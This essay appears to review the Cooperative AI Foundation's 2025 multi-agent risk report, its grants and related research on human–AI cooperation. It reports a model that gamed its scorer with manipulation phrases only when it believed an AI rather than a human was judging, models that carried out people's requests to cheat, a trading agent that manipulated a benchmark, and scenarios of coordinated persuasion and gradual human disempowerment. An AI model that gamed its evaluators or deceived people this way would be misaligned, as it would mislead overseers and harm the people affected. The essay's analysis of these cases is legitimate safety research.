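An AI system might be able to make promises that people can't. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a system that commits to erasing any private information it receives, which people and organisations can't do because they can't forget on demand. Suppose Ruth could manage on very little water in August but doesn't want Peter to know. She might tell his agent how little she needs if she had proof that it would use the figure only to work out a quota and then delete it. As far as the report shows, nobody has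 built a reliable system of this kind for ordinary use, and Ruth would still need some way to check the proof.

The same ability makes threats more believable. A victim of ransomware, software that locks data until the owner pays, is more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data. So Hammond and colleagues want researchers and governments to decide which commitments AI systems may make, and in which areas. They point to existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and suggest that people should keep a role in other high-stakes decisions.

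But a commitment may be believable only because nobody can intervene. Ruth's valve, which holds her to her ration as long as Peter keeps to his, works because she can't open it at will. An emergency override would protect her crop if a sensor broke, but it would also give Peter a reason to doubt her. Keeping people in control therefore makes some commitments less believable, which is probably an acceptable drawback for weapons but perhaps not for every garden tap.

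An override also helps only if someone uses it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but decided to trust it. In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control, because people may defer to a machine's output too readily. They add that human judgement also has flaws, some of which AI might help to correct.

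### Persuasion and oversight

The report's clearest example of a risk involving both people and several AI systems is in the security section. Hammond and colleagues argue that many seemingly independent agents might persuade someone more easily than one agent could. For example, a crop adviser, a water company's assistant and a friendly member of a gardening forum might all recommend that Ruth sell her water rights. If one company runs all three, she has heard only that company's opinion. Splitting the work among several agents would also make the campaign harder to detect.

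The effect on people is a prediction, since the report includes no experiment in which several agents try to persuade someone. The section does include an experiment on manipulation, but the target was another language model. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that described how certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, Llama tried this manipulation in about 4% of cases and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that was supposed to stop at 10. It never tried it when told that a human would score them.

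The "human" was just a word in the instructions, much as the "AI" was a label in the bargaining game by Godazgar and colleagues. The model had also learned about a weakness of language models, so it had no particular reason to try the same phrase on a person. The result shows that a model may adapt an attack to its supposed overseer, but it doesn't show that human overseers are safe.

### Mediators and citizens

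In one sentence of the conflict section, Hammond and colleagues say that AI systems could help solve conflicts by searching for more solutions, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. They cite the mediator that Bakker and colleagues built and the planner that McKee and colleagues tested on networks of players. They warn that people may use AI to gain an advantage over each other. They add that even if AI solved people's cooperation problems, it might create more complicated ones of its own, just as adults can stop children fighting without being immune to conflict themselves.

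Another sentence, in the governance section, suggests that governments could set up platforms for citizens' input. Its sources include work on AI mediators, digital representatives and Polis. These two sentences are nearly all the report has on AI-mediated cooperation, and both present it as a benefit. Hammond and colleagues don't discuss how a mediator might fail, for instance by leaving out one kind of argument.

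People are much more prominent in the section on ethics, which the count above doesn't include. Hammond and colleagues describe a person who gets news from one AI system and social media posts from another. Each system learns from her tastes, which depend partly on what both have already shown her, so the two may narrow her views faster than either would alone. They also worry about "agentic inequality", in which people with powerful agents can out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker agents or none. Ruth's position is close to this if Peter has an agent and she doesn't.

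Another concern is that small amounts of unfairness may add up. Suppose the irrigation board's system has one spare hour of pumping to give away, and the council's system has one grant. Each must choose between Ruth and Peter, who have equal claims. If both systems choose at random, there is an even chance that one neighbour gets both the hour and the grant. If the systems coordinate, each neighbour can get one. This is a good reason to study several systems together, but the cooperation would be between the systems, with Ruth and Peter only receiving the results.

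The ethics section also considers giving one agent several principals. If Ruth and Peter shared an agent, two agents would not need to cooperate, but the one agent would have to respect both neighbours' preferences. Hammond and colleagues point to methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They also note that some researchers doubt whether combining preferences is the right aim.

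### The same road, with and without people

Both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report use driving as an example, which makes a fairly direct comparison possible.

Dafoe and colleagues use self-driving cars to introduce all four cooperative abilities. A car has to understand local conventions, such as which side of the road to use, and judge whether a pedestrian hurrying along while looking at a phone has noticed it. For communication, the car may need to recognise that a police officer's wave means "go", or show the cars behind that it has stopped in a narrow car park because someone ahead is pulling out.

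Other parts of the example concern promises and rules. A driver might let another car cross several lanes of busy traffic, but only if that car commits to moving on rather than staying in front. A congestion charge might leave drivers as a whole better off, and AI could help work out the right price. Some of the questions involve only machines, such as whether cars of different brands could drive safely in a close convoy, but most would also apply if at least one driver were human.

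The 2025 case study tests one of these questions, the clash of conventions, in the ambulance experiment with the American and Indian rules. Hammond and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the training examples and reviewed them by hand. In the simulation, the ambulance came up behind the two fine-tuned models on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, which can interpret images, described the scene to both models in words, and each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run counted as a failure if their choices blocked the ambulance.

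| | 2020 example | 2025 case study |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Self-driving cars, human drivers, a pedestrian and a police officer | Two language models |
| **What they need to get right** | Conventions, signals, promises and rules for all drivers | Which way to pull over |
| **Help if they misunderstand each other** | Signals between drivers, or directions from the officer | None described |
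| **Evidence** | A set of questions | 31 failures in 40 runs, against 2 in 40 for models without the special training |

The later version has a clear measure of failure, a comparison group and published code, while Dafoe and colleagues only raise possibilities. Hammond and colleagues also caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and steer continuously.

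But we can't infer from the failure rate how either model would do with a person. Suppose Ruth learned to drive in India and meets the model with American habits. She pulls left and it pulls right, so at first they block the ambulance as the two models did. She might then notice the problem and follow the other car, or an officer might wave them both to one side. She might also panic, or assume the machine is right and wait for it to move. The Hanabi scores of Hu and colleagues showed that machines are a poor substitute for people in tests like this.

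The report also cites Hu and colleagues when it discusses coordination between strangers, but doesn't mention that they tested their agents with people.

### Why people drop out of view

Hammond and colleagues never say that they decided to leave out human–AI cooperation, or why. Some of the reasons can be found in their scope rules, which they do explain, but the others have to be inferred.

The report's focus on risk goes back at least to December 2023, when Lewis Hammond, its lead author and the foundation's research director, told a workshop on solutions that he had come with "a big list of risks". This focus explains why the report treats mediators only briefly. It doesn't explain why so few of the 33 instances include people in an active role, since all 33 are risks.

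The rule about single systems is the most obvious reason to exclude people, because many problems between a person and an AI system can arise with only one such system. Hammond had already argued, in the abstract of another talk on the forthcoming report, that multi-agent settings present "qualitatively different kinds of risks" from those of a single agent.

However, the rule doesn't settle the matter. If it excludes every risk that can arise with one AI system, however many people are present, then it should arguably exclude the driving case, because a self-driving car and a human driver with a different convention could block an ambulance in the same way. It should also exclude the missile system, which could fail with only its operators involved. If the rule excludes only risks that arise when an AI system has nobody else to interact with, then the case of Ruth and Peter's agent is within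 scope. Hammond and colleagues could reply that failures between AI systems are faster and more widespread, and so not "essentially" the same. That reply is fair for trading programs but less convincing for two cars on a road.

Three of the eight people who wrote the 2020 agenda worked on the report. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo helped lead the section on conflict, which contains the sentence on mediators, and Kate Larson gave advice on conflict and private information. The acknowledgements also thank Allan Dafoe, another of the eight, for helpful discussions.

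A change of authors doesn't explain much, though. Most of the 2020 group also came from multi-agent research, by their own account. The 2025 group had advisers who had written about people and machines, including Iason Gabriel, whose work on AI assistants discusses the claims of users and non-users. Technical researchers can study people too, as they did in the experiments with cooking agents and Hanabi players. Who led each section may matter more, but the list of roles doesn't record what anyone argued for or against.

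**The arrival of language-model agents.** In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues expected machines to do more of the cooperating as they improved. By 2025, Hammond and colleagues thought this was close. They argue that agents that can act and adapt by themselves will have a competitive advantage over systems that keep people in the loop, so more organisations will use them and the agents will increasingly interact. They say researchers had neglected the dangers partly because groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare.

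This is probably the best explanation for the change in emphasis, because it is part of the argument for writing the report. It also fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's later *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American policy research organisation, and is about governing interactions between systems that different actors develop and run. But the explanation is incomplete, because agents acting for people will meet other people as well as other agents, at least until everyone has an agent.

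Practical reasons may also help explain why the new experiments used only language models, though nothing in the report confirms this. The report followed early discussions with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and some of its case studies came from a 2023 hackathon. At a hackathon, it is much easier to run language models against each other than to recruit and pay human participants.

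### Mixed groups

One objection to the report's scope is that a group of people and AI agents is also a multi-agent system. Much of the report supports this view. Hammond and colleagues list people among the possible members of a network and describe AI agents as part of "an ecosystem of other AIs and humans". Dafoe and colleagues also discussed such groups briefly in 2020.

Mixed groups can also fail in ways that wouldn't show up in tests of agents together or of one person with one agent. Suppose Ruth and Amina bargain for themselves over the well, while Peter and a fourth farmer send agents. The two agents agree on a quota within seconds and present it as the only workable plan. Amina doesn't trust it and starts pumping, so Ruth does too. The agents coordinated successfully, and each person reacted sensibly to what she saw, but the group still emptied the well.

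A defender of the report could reply that other fields already study people and machines, as the 2020 agenda acknowledged. Hammond and colleagues sometimes reason in a similar way. On deception, they note that researchers have paid much attention to whether AI will deceive people, and then turn to whether it will deceive other AI. They also point out that safety testing usually assumes a malicious human user. A notice for a seminar on the report, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, says that agents will interact "with each other and with people", but describes the risks of AI–AI interactions as under-appreciated.

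Starting where there has been less work is a reasonable way to set priorities, and Hammond and colleagues say that their list of risk factors isn't exhaustive. But the research elsewhere is mostly about one person with one assistant or teammate, and little of it covers several people and several agents with competing interests. In 2020, the main argument for creating cooperative AI was that the subject was divided among separate fields. If that argument was right, the existence of other fields is a reason to connect their findings with research on AI agents.

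The gap also matters more because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) describes the multi-agent risk report as a basis for policymakers as well as for further research. Policymakers will have to write rules for roads, markets and public services that people and agents share, and places where only agents take part will probably be rare for many years.

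## Risks between people and AI systems that the report leaves out or only touches

Things can go wrong in settings that people share with AI agents even if the agents never interact with one another. People may use agents to cheat, exaggerate to an AI mediator, or give in to persuasion by an AI system. Institutions may stop needing people, and teams of people and machines may lose track of who is responsible for what. The 2025 report excludes risks from single systems. Read strictly, that rule leaves out most of these harms, but a looser reading would fit several of them under the report's existing headings.

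### Letting an agent do the lying

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to get her as much water as it can, and the agent tells Peter that her tank is empty when it is half full. Ruth might not have told that lie herself, but because she didn't ask for it, she can still think of herself as honest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments on this kind of delegation for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Iyad Rahwan also advised on the 2025 report. In the basic task, participants privately watched ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

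| Method of reporting | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | about 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie to cheat, for example by telling the program to report a 1 as a 6, while those who used the dial only had to turn it towards profit. A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and they cheated about as much as the people who had to delegate. The dial may explain part of the effect, because a setting for maximising profit can look like permission to cheat. Relabelling the two ends of the dial made little difference, but the new labels still mentioned profit.

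People mostly instruct today's AI systems in words, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. The human and machine agents behaved very differently. The language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

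In a second task, about tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers, declared their income, and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines this time: on average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

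Some of the honesty in ordinary delegation therefore comes from people who refuse dishonest instructions, and this is lost when the work goes to an obedient machine. Warnings to the models helped. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added after the participant's instructions, but nobody can write a separate ban for every possible lie. Current models may refuse more often than these older ones, although GPT-4 responded to the warnings more readily than the three newer models did.

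The 2025 report probably doesn't cover a person who uses one program to cheat. But Hammond and colleagues worry that AI will remove technical, legal and social barriers to selfish behaviour. Their example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. Human agents' reluctance to cheat is a similar barrier.

The report's heading on selection pressures could also cover dishonest delegation. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hammond and colleagues discuss how competition and human data may give AI agents bad traits, but they say less about the possibility that customers want an agent that will lie for them.

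### Exaggerating to the mediator

An AI mediator that combines people's views may give them a reason to misstate those views. Suppose the three neighbours must set a limit on pumping in August, from 0 (none) to 100 (the normal amount). Ruth wants 20, Peter 50 and Amina 80, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. Amina considers reporting 100.

| Mediator's rule | Result if everyone is honest | Result if Amina reports 100 |
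|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 50 | 56.7 |
| **Median (the middle figure)** | 50 | 50 |

The average of 20, 50 and 80 is 50. If Amina falsely reports 100, the average becomes (20 + 50 + 100)/3, or about 56.7, which is closer to the 80 she wants. Under the median rule, she gains nothing by reporting a higher number, because Peter's 50 is still in the middle. She could change the result only by reporting less than 50, which would lower it. Similarly, Ruth could only raise the result, moving it further from the 20 she wants. Peter already has what he wants, so nobody gains by lying.

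Under the average rule, Ruth can answer Amina's exaggeration by reporting 0. The result goes back to 50, but the reports now make the neighbours look much further apart to the mediator than they are. If Ruth stays honest instead, the result remains shifted in Amina's favour.

The median also has drawbacks. It doesn't change if Amina's trees start to die and she really does need 100. It also works only for questions with a natural order, and the statements the Habermas Machine writes have no obvious middle. Finally, it doesn't protect against fake participants. If Amina registers two fake farmers who both report 100, the five figures are 20, 50, 80, 100 and 100, and the median rises from 50 to 80.

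Hammond and colleagues cite the revelation principle, a general result from economics. It holds that anything a rule can achieve with self-interested participants can also be achieved by a rule that makes it in their interest to be honest. It doesn't guarantee that such a rule will be simple or have good results. Hammond and colleagues also describe research on auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Programs that learn to bid in these auctions can fail to settle on those values. So a rule that works for Ruth, Peter and Amina in person could still fail if they sent AI representatives.

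The evidence on mediators is mostly theoretical. Participants in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues had little reason to lie, because the statements weren't binding. A case study in the 2025 report comes closer to showing deception for gain, although no people took part. In it, a trading program that had learned to maximise its profit manipulated a financial benchmark, which misled others about the state of the market.

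None of the report's 33 instances has a person misleading a mediator, and a strict reading of the scope rule would exclude such a case if the mediator were the only AI system involved. The report's categories could still easily cover it. The section on information asymmetries explains why people with private information may hide or distort it, and the section on security mentions groups of bots that distort ratings, much like Amina's fake farmers. The ethics section names "incentive compatibility", the property that makes honesty the best strategy under the median rule, as something to work out for an agent with several principals.

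### Persuasion and pressure

An AI system can steer people without telling them anything false. Suppose Peter's agent wants Ruth to leave her autumn field unplanted so that Peter has more water. Ruth puts the chance of a dry autumn at 30%, and she will leave the field unplanted only if the chance is at least 50%. The agent offers to pay for a forecast. It can choose the forecaster, but it has to show Ruth the result.

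A perfect forecaster would warn of a dry autumn in 30 years out of 100, and Ruth would leave the field empty in those 30. The agent instead picks a forecaster that warns before every dry autumn and also before three in seven wet ones. Over 100 years, it gives 30 correct warnings and 30 false alarms. After a warning, the chance of a dry autumn is exactly 50%, and Ruth leaves the field empty. She therefore leaves it empty in 60 years instead of 30, even though she knew how the forecaster worked and nobody lied to her.

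Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Hammond and colleagues include it in "information design", which they propose in the 2025 report as a remedy for information asymmetries. Whether it is a remedy or a manipulation depends largely on whose interests the designer serves. An irrigation board could use the same method to stop farmers from draining the well.

Companies already use software to push people in less subtle ways. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that urged drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and raise prices, and a writing tool that turned vague requests into false but specific product reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the tool's maker. The drivers and shoppers were dealing with someone else's system, as Ruth is with Peter's agent. These cases are good evidence that such pressure happens, but they don't show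 how much it changes what people do.

Hammond and colleagues also expect more capable agents to adapt to each target by gathering personal information, tailoring messages and changing tactics according to the response. They warn of threats too, such as threats to reveal secrets that an AI surveillance tool has found.

The 2025 report covers this harm better than the others in this section, under coercion and "social engineering at scale". It covers persuasion by a single agent less well. That is a serious gap if one very persuasive agent can do most of what a group can, because testing only groups would then miss the main source of the danger. Having several agents can also protect people. If Ruth's own assistant had checked the forecaster's record and found her a better forecaster, Peter's agent would have had much less influence.

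### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of society even without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit also led the multi-agent risk report's section on emergent agency.

1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers.
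2. AI systems will gradually become able to do more of what institutions need people for.
3. Competition will push institutions to use AI instead of people, even if nobody wants people to lose influence.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose some of their power over them, and the institutions have less reason to serve people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less economic power, for example, find it harder to influence politics.
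6. Human influence could therefore fall so far that people can't win it back, which the paper regards as an existential catastrophe.

The irrigation board is a small example. At first, the forty farmers pay most of its fees, repair its channels and sit on its committees. If they stop, the valley has no water system, so the board listens to them. Later, machines do the repairs, software drafts the quotas and a data centre that needs cooling water pays most of the fees. Each change may well have saved money, but the farmers can no longer stop the system by withdrawing their money and work, though they can still complain and vote.

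One objection to the first step is that institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing them. Governments support children and pensioners who do no paid work, and laws, elections and ordinary decency would still exist in an economy run by machines. This weakens the first step but doesn't refute it, because children and pensioners have relatives who work and vote, and laws protect people only as long as someone with power enforces them. Perhaps the most important open question in the argument is how much protection would remain if nobody's work were needed.

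*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People may not let that happen. Farmers who see the board's attention shift to the data centre could vote to limit its water, and workers who lose their jobs could demand a slower pace. A defender of these accounts could reply that a country or company that slows down may lose to one that doesn't, so even a slowdown with popular support could fail without international agreement.

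Resistance may also come from people who no longer consider an arrangement legitimate. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such people resist, get round or abandon it until it collapses. This happens only while the arrangement still needs them. A farmers' boycott would ruin the early board but barely affect the later one. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

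Money may not be enough to solve the problem either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which AI takes over so many jobs that people can't afford basic necessities, and suggests making sure their needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent that outcome. But the farmers' income would then depend on whoever paid it, and if the farmers had lost their influence, they could do little to keep it.

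Direct evidence for the whole chain is lacking, and *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research and data collection. The 2025 report mentions a small, harmless case in which bots meant to improve an online forum ended up talking to each other and pushing the human members aside. This illustrates how people can become marginal without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that the same would happen in a government.

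The argument fits the 2025 report well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as an unintended multi-agent risk, and the 2025 report's headings on network effects and selection pressures describe parts of the mechanism. Two of the report's contributors, Kulveit and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, have written the two accounts that *Why do we need social singularity?* examines. But Hammond and colleagues do little more than cite the idea in a sentence about an eventual "loss of control". This may be because, as they say, they wanted concrete examples on a more modest scale than earlier writing on catastrophe.

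### Trust and blame inside teams

Cooperation between people and machines that share a goal can fail in less dramatic ways. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on such failures in journalism and creative work, office work, education and science, healthcare, and defence, and sorts the problems into six groups.

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
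| **Trust miscalibration** | People rely on AI too much, or reject it after one visible mistake |
| **Cognitive burden** | Checking the AI's work takes more attention than people have |
| **Accountability gap** | Nobody knows who is responsible for a decision |
| **Capability erosion** | People lose skills that they no longer practise |
| **Goal misalignment** | The AI system pursues a target, such as speed, at the expense of what people value |
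| **AI anxiety and technostress** | Fear for their jobs and constantly changing tools wear people out |

Both kinds of misplaced trust can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one week in five is a heatwave, and Ruth's assistant gives the right advice on watering in 90% of ordinary weeks but only 50% of heatwave weeks. Ruth alone is right 70% of the time in any week. If she always follows the assistant, she is right 82% of the time, and if she gives up on it after one bad week, that falls to 70%. If she follows it except in heatwaves, she is right 86% of the time. But to do that she has to know the limits of the assistant's knowledge and of her own, and Ahmed and colleagues report that people are often poor judges of what they know.

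The review follows a team through four stages: dividing up the work, doing it, giving feedback and using the system over the long term. A mistake in an early stage can cause others later. Suppose the irrigation board gives Amina five agents to supervise but doesn't say who makes the final decision. One agent uses another's forecast to set a quota, so an error in the forecast is hard to spot in the quota. She gets too many warnings to read and begins to approve whatever looks sensible. After a year she is out of practice at setting quotas herself, and when a bad quota ruins a crop, the board blames her.

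Amina may blame herself as well. Ahmed and colleagues describe research in which people working with AI tended to take the blame for failures but share the credit for successes. They also warn that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Detailed explanations are supposed to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but a tired doctor may find them too much to read and accept the advice. Designs that make people stop and think before accepting advice may help them keep their skills, but they add work and frustration.

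The sequence of events in Amina's story is plausible but has not been established. Earlier studies provide evidence for the individual problems, but the evidence for the links between them is weaker. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their model is theoretical and that the strength and direction of its links remain largely untested. Most of the research they reviewed was also short-term, whereas skills and trust may take months or years to change.

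The 2025 report covers blame fairly well. Hammond and colleagues discuss how responsibility can become diffuse when several AI systems act together, and how courts might divide liability among them. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, appears only in the footnote about people in the loop. The report has almost nothing on workload, lost skills or stress. The scope rule gives a reason to leave these out, since one person with one assistant can suffer from all three. That reason is much weaker for someone like Amina, whose difficulties come partly from the number of agents she supervises and the way errors pass between them.

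### Which of these are failures of cooperation?

On the strict definition by Dafoe and colleagues, a failure of cooperation has to waste something: somebody could have gained without anyone else losing.

**Dishonest delegation** doesn't usually meet this test. In the tax experiment, the money participants kept by cheating would otherwise have gone to the Red Cross, and the participant and the machine worked together well. This is misuse, and it may also be a failure of alignment in the broad sense used by Gabriel and colleagues, in which an assistant has obligations to society as well as to its user. It becomes a failure of cooperation when lying is so common that Ruth and Peter no longer believe even true promises and both go back to pumping freely.

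**Gaming a mediator** is less clear-cut. When Amina moves the limit from 50 to 56.7, she gains and Ruth loses, but nothing is wasted, because no other limit would have suited all three neighbours better. Waste can arise when neighbours have more than one thing to settle. Suppose Ruth and Peter have ten hours of pumping to share in July and ten in August. An hour is worth 2 to Ruth in July and 1 in August, and for Peter it is the other way round. If each claims to need both months equally, an even split of each month gives each 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15. If they had been honest, Ruth could have taken all of July and Peter all of August, for 20 each.

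Persuasion by an AI agent is mostly a misuse problem if someone directs the agent to do it, and an alignment problem if the agent does it against its principal's wishes. It damages cooperation later, by causing distrust. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents able to persuade and deceive will get little trust by default, so people may turn down good offers from honest agents as well as bad offers from dishonest ones.

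Gradual disempowerment could be a failure of cooperation on a very large scale. Each company may gain by replacing its workers with AI, even if everyone, including the owners, would prefer that people stay in control. Aligning each AI system with its principal wouldn't help, since every system might already be doing what its principal wants. But if a few owners prefer that everyone else lose influence, the problem is a struggle for power, and better bargaining may not solve it.

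Among the failures of human–AI teams, burnout and lost skills belong mainly to workplace safety, and questions of blame belong to law and management. Misplaced trust, however, is very close to what the 2025 report calls miscoordination. Ruth and her assistant want the same harvest but get a worse one because she follows its advice at the wrong times. The report applies the term to two cars that pull over in different directions, and there is no obvious reason not to apply it when one of the drivers is a person.

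## 2021–2026: what the foundation and other safety agendas chose to support

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded very little research on cooperation between people and AI systems, and its current rules exclude most of it. It has shown more interest in AI that helps people cooperate with each other, especially at its events since 2025, but the $10 million funding call it joined in June 2026 excludes that too.

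### From a broad mission to a list of areas

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the foundation's entry on the EA Forum. On an early website, it defined the "cooperative intelligence" in its mission as the skills needed to promote cooperation between "humans, machines, or organisations".

The Cooperative AI Foundation also planned to favour improvements that would probably not happen without its support. This preference works against research on assistants and their users, which companies already have a commercial reason to do. Still, some of the foundation's early money went to people interested in the subject. On its first grants page, the foundation described the work of Christian Schroeder de Witt, whom it supported at Oxford, as mainly multi-agent learning and human–AI interaction.

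The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy for that year that systematic work on cooperation between AI agents, and between AI and people, was still in its infancy. But its case for urgency was about AI–AI interaction. It argued that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research dealt with that subject, and that systems that are safe on their own can do harm together. It also hoped that AI would eventually help people with problems such as war and climate change.

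In 2024 the foundation set up a new grant programme and kept its scope as wide as possible. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), a large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and the foundation funded only three, for about £660,000. Even counting two more that were under revision, it had used less than half of its budget for the year. In December 2024 it therefore replaced the wide scope with a list of research areas and required applicants to choose from it. It gave priority to measuring what AI systems can do and tend to do in situations where cooperation matters.

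Under the new rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, a multi-agent problem typically involves several artificial agents, or several people and at least one artificial agent. The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. It is also much less likely to give a high score to work in which everyone has the same goal, because it believes the most important failures happen when goals differ.

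Research on Ruth and her own assistant fits these rules poorly because it involves one person, one AI system and a shared goal. Research on Ruth's negotiation with Peter's agent meets the definition, since it involves two people with different interests and an artificial agent.

### What the grant page excludes

One area on the list is AI for facilitating human cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites work on tools for making collective decisions, negotiating and designing institutions, especially for climate change, armed conflict, large democracies and societies with many AI agents. The AI system has to deal directly with people's conflicting interests. A program that only summarised the forty farmers' comments would probably not qualify, but one that searched for a quota they could all accept might, if the results also applied to problems larger than those of one valley.

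The same page has the clearest exclusion of human–AI cooperation in any of the foundation's rules. The foundation does not expect to fund work on cooperation "between individual humans and AI systems". Strictly, this applies only to the area about helping groups of people, so an applicant could still propose a study of Ruth's dealings with Peter's agent under another area, such as the one on what AI systems can do. But the applicant would have to make the case for it, because none of the six areas is specifically about people dealing with AI systems.

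The foundation also doesn't expect to fund work on self-driving cars unless its conclusions apply to other important problems. Dafoe and colleagues used self-driving cars to introduce all four cooperative abilities in 2020.

The grant page has no date, but it belongs to the list of areas that the foundation introduced in December 2024. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for its researchers with a deadline of 18 January 2025, also mentions the updated priorities. The sentence about individual humans and AI systems therefore probably dates from December 2024 or later. If it was there from the start, it came about two months before the 2025 report.

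The motive may have been mostly practical. The foundation writes that this area attracts many out-of-scope applications, including most uses of interactive chatbots. In 2024, almost anyone building a chatbot could have claimed to be helping people cooperate with AI.

### Seventeen grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation's choices are easier to judge from its grants than from its rules. It had described 12 grants by December 2024 and another five by July 2025, with four more still to be published.

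The count below groups these 17 grants by whose cooperation each summary mainly describes. A grant counts as human–AI only if people interact directly with an AI system. It doesn't count if people only judge what AI agents do, or if the summary mentions people as one possible kind of partner. Grants for combining people's preferences or supporting their negotiations count as AI-mediated.

| Type | First 12 grants | Next 5 grants | Total | Money |
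|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI–AI interaction** | 10 | 2 | 12 | About $2.2 million, plus £176,370, €172,000 and 373,000 Swedish kronor |
| **Human–AI cooperation** | 1 | 0 | 1 | $450,000 |
| **AI-mediated cooperation** | 1 | 1 | 2 | $446,971 |
| **No particular partner** | 0 | 2 | 2 | £74,344 and 639,830 Swedish kronor |

The only human–AI grant, one of the three largest, went to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, who planned to test how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about morals in conversations with people.

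One of the two AI-mediated grants supports Finale Doshi-Velez's work on negotiation in humanitarian crises, which includes tests with real frontline negotiators. She had also worked with Bertino on the 2020 paper that put people first. The other went to Ariel Procaccia for research on how an AI system should act for several people who want different things. One method he is studying chooses the option with the largest product of everyone's utilities, or equivalently the largest geometric mean. If one person used a scale ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the same option would win, so the method doesn't require people to measure utility on a common scale.

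Three of the grants counted as AI–AI could arguably be counted as human–AI. The Oxford laboratory also studies people, whose varied strategies and norms are hard for AI systems to adapt to. A project at Michigan on measuring cooperativeness may include people as well as AI agents, and in one at Stanford, people judge whether agents helped or hindered each other. Reclassifying all three would give four human–AI grants and nine AI–AI grants.

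The foundation lists its grants in order, and the first seven were all about AI–AI interaction, so the table doesn't show human–AI cooperation fading after a strong start. The later fall from one human–AI grant to none is too small to show a trend. The list also depends on who applied, and the foundation had trouble finding enough good proposals of any kind.

### Democracy at the foundation's events

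Since 2025, the foundation has given AI-mediated cooperation more attention than its grants suggest. In May 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined its board. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, credit Tang with an important role in building Join.gov.tw, a website where citizens' proposals led to better tax software and new rules on cancer treatment. They expected the foundation's research to be guided in part by Tang's work on "Plurality", the use of technology to help people collaborate across social differences.

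Tang joined a board that still had close ties to the founding texts. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, an official British register, lists Allan Dafoe as a trustee and Gillian Hadfield, who worked on the *Nature* comment, as chair. Graepel, who worked on both texts, joined in October 2025, according to the foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. The replacement of founders by new people therefore doesn't explain why the foundation narrowed its grant-making.

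At a retreat the Cooperative AI Foundation held in 2025, participants discussed what success would look like if AI helped people solve major cooperation problems. The foundation's *What Would Success Look Like* describes the ideal as a government that can learn what large numbers of people want and that gives them good reasons to take part honestly. Participants wanted people to be able to change their minds along the way. They also worried about biased systems, malicious actors and the risk of helping authoritarian governments.

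Their plan was to start with low-stakes decisions, perhaps in California, Taiwan or Estonia, and move to more important ones as people came to trust the tools. This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the grant page's request that applicants show how their work would help with high-stakes problems. An irrigation board would be a good place to start, but researchers working with one would have to show how setting a quota for forty farms could help with much larger problems.

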